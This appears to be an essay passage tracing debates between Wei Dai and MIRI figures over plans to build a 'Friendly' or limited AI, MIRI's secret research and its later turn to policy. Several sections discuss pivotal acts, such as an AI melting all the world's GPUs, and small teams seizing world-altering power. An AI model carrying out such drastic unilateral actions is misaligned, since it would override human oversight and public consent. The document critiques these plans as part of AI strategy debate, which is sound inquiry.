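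Dai answered Steve's argument in August 2013, when another commenter brought it up. He thought Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction were good examples of ideas that had looked right and then "turned out to be incomplete / not quite right". If a Friendly AI team produced ideas of about that quality, he didn't see how the team could become confident that they were complete and correct.

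Steve's examples show that progress of this kind is possible, and a flawed theory is often very useful. Scientists spent years finding the problems in Solomonoff induction, and nothing terrible happened in the meantime. But Dai's point was that an AI might make a theory's flaws permanent.

### Philosophy's record

Dai developed this into a general argument in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). Taking an "outside view" means judging a project by how similar projects turned out, and Dai thought the most similar projects were attempts to solve philosophical problems. Philosophers had often made progress but had fully solved almost no significant problem. A Friendly AI design would contain many philosophical assumptions, some of which might govern the future forever. Dai asked why a team should aim for such a design now if it could foresee that it would never meet very high standards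 of proof for those assumptions.

One commenter objected that philosophy's record is biased, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once someone solves it. Much of what Newton called philosophy is now physics. Dai replied that people could check the answers to most of the problems that became sciences, by experiment or mathematical proof, and that the problems in Friendly AI didn't seem to be like that. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell beforehand which problems would be easy.

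Yudkowsky expected the true answers to be short, perhaps a page or less, once people had cleared up their confusion. Dai pointed out that the answer to whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science, fits in a single bit, and that the hard part is knowing an answer is right. For philosophical answers, he knew of no way to do that except to keep looking for holes and slowly gain confidence.

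Yudkowsky also denied that most philosophers belonged in the comparison, since their ways of thinking were so unlike his. He said he would be nervous if someone like Gary Drescher, whose approach he considered close to his own, had spent decades on one of these problems with the same methods. Dai asked whether the inventors of utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory counted, since they had missed problems that others found later. He also asked whether he himself counted, having independently reached some of Yudkowsky's ideas about decision theory. Yudkowsky used to say he had solved metaethics, but Dai had found that solution wholly unsatisfying. Dai was afraid that Yudkowsky would take on these problems and "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly". Apart from the danger of bringing AGI closer, he wasn't much worried that Yudkowsky would fail and waste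 donors' money.

Paul Christiano, a researcher then affiliated with MIRI, questioned whether a good outcome required solving these problems. He suggested that people might build machines that pursue what humans would have wanted after thinking longer, or that leave humans in control so they can keep making choices. Dai replied that "remain in control" was hard to define, because an AGI would inevitably influence people's choices. He also expected less careful people to deploy each new advance while the careful ones were still working out how to control it.

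Christiano then tried to find out how much harm Dai would accept. Christiano would tentatively favour a project that brought serious safety work forward by twice as much as it brought AI forward, and he would consider ten times as much a clear win. He had once put the cutoff near 1.1, until Shulman persuaded him to raise it. Christiano thought Dai would reject such a project at any ratio. Dai didn't name a ratio, but argued that safety work depends on the AI's design, so people can't do much of it ahead of time, and each new design would put the careful developers behind again.

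### MIRI's chance of success

The argument with Yudkowsky had begun after a reader asked, in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), what such an estimate was based on. Yudkowsky disliked answering with reference classes, which he thought people used to say that nobody had the right to attempt anything heroic. He argued to Shulman the same year that if something threatens to wipe out humanity, people should work on it directly, and that cleverer indirect plans mostly lose the opportunities that come from engaging with the problem.

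He was also unconvinced that MIRI's work could be expected to do harm. Dai replied that every AGI researcher felt the same way about their own work. Yudkowsky said that good deeds often achieve nothing but rarely backfire completely, and that it had taken him years to accept that AGI research was an exception. Dai thought there were other exceptions, such as research that might lead to biological disasters or new superweapons.

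When Yudkowsky asked for a concrete alternative, Dai listed his earlier proposals along with research on strategy. He also wanted to persuade a government to use large-scale intelligence enhancement to gain an unbeatable technological lead.

Dai believed that researchers couldn't start on many problems specific to Friendliness until they were most of the way to building an AGI. If so, a proper feasibility study would have to develop much of the dangerous knowledge it was supposed to assess. Another participant answered that researchers could start on some Friendliness problems right away. Dai agreed but said MIRI was concentrating instead on decision theory and logical uncertainty, which he thought would bring AGI closer. One reader disagreed, and thought MIRI's work on self-modifying systems had more to do with keeping an AI's goals stable than with making it more intelligent.

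### Muehlhauser's reasons for doing the research anyway

Around the start of September 2013, Muehlhauser replied under the 2012 post on team sanity. He said MIRI was still years away from recruiting a Friendly AI team, and he was less confident than Yudkowsky that it should ever try to build Friendly AI. He expected the job to need enormous resources and thought a non-profit had a slim chance of finishing before the rest of the world built AGI. He thought a non-profit was about equally unlikely to speed up AGI much. If that is true, it removes a large part of Dai's objection.

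Muehlhauser valued the research partly because it would teach MIRI how much of the problem's difficulty was mathematical and how much philosophical, which parts outsiders could do, and which parts to keep secret. He told Open Philanthropy in *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* that his reasons for moving from strategy to technical work differed somewhat from Yudkowsky's. When Dai asked what the work had taught MIRI so far, Muehlhauser answered that it had taught them very little because it had only just begun. Dai thought this was very little information for the resources spent.

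Muehlhauser also asked whether Dai would prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40. Dai wasn't sure, because an AI indifferent to people might just kill them, but one that was nearly Friendly might care about human experience in a slightly wrong way and fill the universe with suffering. Muehlhauser said an earlier discussion had persuaded him of this. He thought the important question was how much an attempt at Friendly AI raised the chance of such an outcome, and he expected work on Friendly AI to reveal more about that than any other research would.

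Dai would have preferred MIRI to draw people into working on strategy. Muehlhauser answered that most of MIRI's publications were already about strategy, but that Yudkowsky and Shulman had worked out many arguments years earlier and never written them down, despite his efforts to get them to. Dai found this crazy. Outsiders could not check unwritten reasoning, and outside checking was one of the few protections against a team's shared mistakes.

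Muehlhauser suspected that Dai mainly feared MIRI would be unable to abandon its mission. He didn't believe that even Yudkowsky would go ahead if evidence of danger kept mounting. Dai was less sure of Yudkowsky, but said he worried more about the other people MIRI was getting interested in these problems, and whose papers would draw in still more. If MIRI later decided the work was too dangerous, Dai asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?"

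Muehlhauser passed on a suggestion from Yudkowsky that the three of them talk it over when Dai came to town in a few days. Dai was due to attend a MIRI workshop on decision theory, one of the subjects he had worried about. A reader asked whether he was afraid of adding fuel to the fire. Dai said he was human and had conflicting motivations, and that he was going because he was curious where the participants would take the theory.

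## Did the argument change what MIRI and its community did?

There is little sign that Dai's argument changed what MIRI and its community did. By 2024 MIRI's leaders held a view close to the one he had argued for in 2011, but they attributed their changes in strategy to their own research results and the pace of AI progress.

Dai's exchange with Muehlhauser in September 2013 had no visible effect on Yudkowsky. On 27 October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky and two other sceptics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling Friendliness by itself, "so our mission: just go do it". MIRI's strategy was to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems and to find the money to pay them.

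Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly be thinking about building its own Friendly AI or producing research that anyone could use. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of approaching an arbitrary AGI project 30 years later with results that would make its AI safe. He said the work didn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but whoever did it would need, from the start, far more concern for safety than any existing project had. He thought that starting with a Friendly design would still leave a lot of freedom in how to fill in the parts, but that fitting one onto a finished AI probably wouldn't work.

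Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale, and thought developers could add safety later if enough technical work on it already existed. If he was right, MIRI could have helped other people's projects without planning a team of its own.

Muehlhauser also wanted to concentrate on technical research because he expected it to attract stronger thinkers and more academic interest than strategy work would, and because other groups had taken over much of the strategy and community-building. He was also starting a reading group on a draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to get some participants in MIRI's mathematical workshops to think about strategy too. Dai had wanted MIRI to draw people into strategy, but Muehlhauser didn't connect the reading group with Dai.

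### A more limited AI

MIRI's goal became less ambitious over the next few years. One commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalled a deliberate switch around 2016, but was not very confident of the date. Until then, MIRI had hoped to design a "sovereign" AI, which would work out what humanity would want and act on it. Afterwards, it hoped for an AI that would accept correction and do just enough science and engineering to stabilise the world, so that a team of people, probably uploaded ones, could then solve the full problem.

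This picture was in MIRI's published documents by December 2017. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future:

1. Anyone who hurried to fix the best possible future in place would probably make catastrophic mistakes, so humanity needs a stable period in which to think.
2. Before that, somebody has to end the period in which AGI could destroy everything at any time.
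3. Ending it will probably take a powerful new technology, and the likeliest way to get one soon enough is an AGI that carries out a small set of concrete tasks.
4. That AGI should have as few capabilities as the job allows, because each extra one makes alignment harder.
5. Its builders need a technological lead, strong secrecy, trustworthy leadership and a detailed understanding of how their system works. MIRI didn't believe that any existing project qualified.

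The first step is very close to Dai's 2013 warning about making philosophical assumptions permanent. Of all MIRI's changes, this one looks most like an answer to him. But the appeal doesn't mention him, and he doesn't seem to have regarded the change as an answer. In the comments on a later MIRI post, a reader named Issa complained that MIRI had never explained why it switched from a sovereign to a limited AI, and cited the same complaint from Dai.

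In the post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected people who had taken the list for the organisation's own plan. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI itself was trying to understand which kinds of AGI people could align, and was "not trying to develop AGI". Its public position was therefore far from "just go do it". In 2025 the commenter jessicata recalled that people at MIRI had discussed possible pivotal acts, such as melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. When jessicata suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, the answer was that the act had to be much bigger. Jessicata couldn't tell how much of this MIRI hoped to do itself.

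Dai acknowledged in 2025 that a limited AI depends on less philosophy than a sovereign, but he thought it would still depend on some, such as decision theory. He also doubted that there was a good task to give it. If an AI burned all the GPUs, he wrote, people would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. Yudkowsky had a different task in mind, which he kept secret, but Dai thought it had similar problems. A limited AI may also be worse than a sovereign at keeping power out of a few people's hands. Jessicata quoted an article on such systems which conceded that they tempt their users for as long as they are in use, whereas a sovereign mostly tempts people while they are developing it.

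### Research behind closed doors

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the organisation's senior staff now thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed. MIRI began hiring software engineers for a new line of research, which looked for an alternative to gradient descent that would be easier to understand and align. Gradient descent is the method behind modern machine learning. In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless someone specifically decided to release them.

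One reason Soares gave was that MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time and did outsiders little good. Another was that researchers who worried that an idea might speed up AI had been avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely when they could work in private.

The worry came from not knowing what an insight would lead to. Soares compared MIRI's ideas with two examples. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It doesn't make any computation faster, and Soares thought that if MIRI's ideas were like that, MIRI should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat on its own, but it was central to how people discovered the machine learning that can. Soares found it very hard to predict which example MIRI's ideas would resemble.

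Dai had raised the same difficulty with Muehlhauser in 2012. Logical induction was MIRI's main result on logical uncertainty, one of the topics Dai had called dual-use. Anna Salamon, by then a MIRI board member, recalled that the organisation had tried "paranoidly" to make sure the method wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

Still, MIRI may not have learned this caution from Dai, because its staff were already wary of publishing in 2011. It also responded by continuing the research and keeping the results secret, an approach Dai had never trusted. Soares accepted that MIRI would lose feedback from outside researchers by working in secret, and Dai thought a small team working quickly and in secret couldn't be relied on to check its own work.

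Soares noted in 2018 that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or MIRI's decision theories, which is some evidence that the publications hadn't done the damage Dai feared. He also listed updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed, among the ideas MIRI had helped to develop. Dai's influence on MIRI's mathematics is therefore easier to document than his influence on its strategy.

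### The turn to policy

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, and MIRI spent the next two years looking for something better.

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in a strategy update that its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024). Research now came after policy and public communication. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had lost hope of anyone solving alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, and in a poll of most of its researchers in late 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum,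 the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

One staff member dissented in the update, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, but MIRI kept to the new direction. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and in its end-of-year update MIRI (2024) described several new teams for carrying out the strategy. In December 2025 Habryka described MIRI as still working toward an international ban, perhaps followed by a programme of intelligence amplification.

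The 2024 update also contains the nearest thing to Dai's old conclusion. Soares and Yudkowsky, it reports, both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". People should enhance human minds first, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. This is very close to Dai's intelligence threshold, as well as to his proposal. (MIRI didn't plan to do the enhancing. A staff member thought it should probably encourage others to work on that instead.)

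Dai had reservations about the update. He commented that his main disagreement with MIRI in 2011 had been over its confidence that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and that he now thought it was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment was. He put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of losing most of the future's value even if alignment succeeded at about 50% too, which makes roughly 75% overall. He wanted MIRI to use other arguments for a pause as well, so that apparent progress on alignment wouldn't discredit the whole case.

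A MIRI staff member replied that the organisation did mention other arguments, but that the difficulty of alignment was the one that mattered to its position. The staff member would have been much less keen on government intervention if alignment were not difficult, and said that if AI had been easy to use for concrete tasks, the priority would have been to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world. This is only one person's view, but it suggests that some people at MIRI would still have favoured something like the limited-AI plan if they had thought it feasible. Dai's objections to the plan would have applied even if it had been feasible.

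### Agreement without credit

Dai doesn't claim to have persuaded MIRI to change its plan. In 2025 he wrote that MIRI gave up the plan mainly because of new evidence about the technical difficulty of alignment. He also wrote that his own arguments never became part of the consensus on LessWrong, because MIRI and its supporters had argued against them. No known statement by anyone at MIRI credits Dai for a change of strategy, and Bourgon's history of the organisation's strategy doesn't mention the debate. The arguments may have had an effect in private, since Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both knew them well, but nobody has reported one.

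Dai also recalled that Yudkowsky hadn't answered many of his posts and comments. Elsewhere Dai admitted that he might not have argued hard enough, because he had benefited from Yudkowsky's view of the problem. It made Dai's work on decision theory look centrally important, and it came with a community that took his ideas seriously.

Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's stance did real harm to one alternative, putting intelligence amplification first. Justin Shovelain's 2011 case for it had seemed to be gaining support, and then Dai heard no more about it. He would find it "rather surprising" if this had nothing to do with Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI directly. But he said he had no direct evidence, and he wasn't part of any in-person rationalist community where he might have seen what happened. He also thought that people who deferred to Yudkowsky had probably taken note of the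 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky preferred Friendly AI.

Commenters in the same thread offered other explanations. One called the 2008 passage a "fairly tepid rejection" and didn't remember it having any influence. This person had passed over amplification between 2011 and 2021 because other work seemed a better use of their skills. They now thought this was a mistake, since almost nobody else was working on it. They also recalled several people who assumed that MIRI was already doing so. Another commenter blamed the idea itself, saying that it sounds like eugenics, offends people's grandmothers and brings no quick benefit to those who work on it. Dai's own conduct fits the first commenter's account. He stopped pressing the case because it didn't seem to be his comparative advantage and Shovelain appeared to be handling it.

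### Five reasons, restated in 2025

Dai's December 2025 post was partly an attempt to finally get his arguments established. He expected defenders of the old plan to say that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying. He answered that it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be easy, and gave five reasons. Three of them date at least partly from 2012 or earlier.

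| Reason given in 2025 | Had Dai argued it by 2012? |
|---|---|
| MIRI would have built its own new and disputed philosophy into the AI | Partly; the full argument came in 2013 |
| A small team couldn't find all the hidden safety problems | Yes, in substance |
| Success would have given a small group world-altering power | Apparently not |
| Most of the world would have objected if it had known | Apparently not |
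| The plan encouraged rivals and drowned out calls for a pause | Yes, as a prediction |

On philosophy, Dai quoted an old reply in which he had asked Yudkowsky who would catch the mistakes of a team's only philosopher. The same question came up under Muehlhauser's recruiting post in 2012. Dai's comment about flawed safety proofs, which raised the issue of hidden problems, dates from May 2012 or earlier. The 2025 version adds that a small team could never justify enough confidence to switch its AI on, so the plan was either pointless, because a careful team would never use the AI, or reckless.

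The reasons about power and consent seem to be newer. In 2011 and 2012 Dai mostly argued that the team would fail or help others to fail, but these two reasons apply even if it succeeds. He compared the reason about consent to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which opposes building a superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

Byrnes accepted most of the faults on the list but didn't think they settled the matter. As he understood it, the case for the plan was that it was very bad but every other plan was worse, so an argument against it had to compare it with another plan. He expected whoever built superintelligence to have nearly all the same faults. Even an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would, he thought, improvise its philosophy, miss hidden problems, put a few key people in a position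 to seize power and expose the world to a risk most people didn't want. If it waited for global agreement, someone else would build superintelligence first.

This reply depends on Byrnes's belief that superintelligence needs ideas more than computing power, which would make superintelligence very hard to prevent for long. Dai's alternative was still to delay AI while making people smarter, and he agreed that he should have put it in the post. Four of his reasons count heavily against building Friendly AI if a long delay is possible, but otherwise they describe problems that humanity will have anyway.

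Another commenter thought a team should probably go ahead if it had a real solution that had been checked many times and a fair process for deciding how to use it. Dai asked what that process could possibly be, given the plan's need for speed and secrecy. He would also want the solution scrutinized on the scale of cryptography's open competitions, by thousands of leading researchers over years or decades. The commenter replied that experts can build reasonably secure systems even though many other people are wrongly confident in theirs.

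The same commenter thought nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first. Dai said he'd be more inclined to excuse MIRI if it had said, while pursuing its plan, that nobody should build AGI, but he couldn't recall it doing so. He wouldn't endorse the argument for building a safe one first, because people tend to see themselves as careful and everyone else as reckless.

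### Did the plan spur DeepMind?

The fifth reason is a historical claim, and Dai's evidence for it is fairly thin. According to an article he cited, Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Peter Thiel. Dai also named OpenAI but didn't describe how MIRI's plan had influenced it.

Byrnes objected that this treats as one thing Yudkowsky's plan to build a Friendly AI and his efforts to draw attention to how important superhuman AI would be. The talk and the introduction belong with those efforts, if anywhere, and in 2000 Yudkowsky didn't yet believe that AI was dangerous. Byrnes would be surprised if Demis Hassabis had founded DeepMind partly to beat MIRI. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to build nothing powerful, since DeepMind's technical approach was very different. Byrnes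 thought that drawing attention to superhuman AI had probably brought it closer, but that it had also helped create the field of alignment. Dai himself had urged the Institute in 2004 to publicise the danger. Another reader asked Dai for specific instances of MIRI's plan encouraging rivals.

Dai's published argument also came too late to prevent the founding of DeepMind, which already existed when *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* appeared in 2011. Only his 2004 advice came early enough to have had a chance.

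### What others conceded

Habryka had disputed Dai's account of the plan, but he moved somewhat closer to Dai's position after rereading the old threads. He was more convinced that there had been a real debate, in which people argued for simply building a Friendly AI and against strategies such as intelligence amplification. Those strategies now looked to him like much better options, and he thought Dai deserved some credit for seeing this at the time. But he didn't think Yudkowsky lost much credit, because Yudkowsky had always given Dai's view a substantial chance of being right.

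Habryka also gave MIRI credit for stopping when its confidential research failed, as Shulman had said a careful team would. But Dai thought the world had been lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas "fell wide of the mark", because if they had almost worked, MIRI might well have destroyed it. Research that plainly isn't working is easier to abandon than a design that looks nearly finished, so the episode is a fairly weak test of whether the team would have stopped if its research had seemed close to succeeding.

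In a separate post, Dai listed three "founder effects", ideas he believed the field had inherited from Yudkowsky and should drop. The first was that the main plan is to race to build a Friendly AI before someone builds an unfriendly one. The second was that metaethics is already solved, leaving decision theory as the most important philosophical problem. The third was that alignment researchers can resolve the remaining philosophical problems as they go. Dai noted that Yudkowsky was now trying hard to undo the first, and asked others to work on the other two.

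Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, defended racing to build a friendly AI. She thought people should also try to ban unfriendly AI, since a good plan can have several parts. In her view, even very successful regulation would only delay unfriendly AI, so the final solution had to come from technical research. She also thought that theoretical computer science had made the old philosophical problems more tractable than they had been for academic philosophers.

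A commenter objected that even if a friendly AI has to come first, building one doesn't have to be the main plan, the one that gets the most resources. The commenter said OpenAI had made this mistake when it went from wanting AGI to benefit everyone to wanting to be the one that built it. Kosoy answered that OpenAI's methods couldn't solve alignment at all, whereas she was racing to solve it. By "racing" she meant working with others to solve it as fast as possible, rather than trying to beat them to it. She had also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and OpenAI hadn't.
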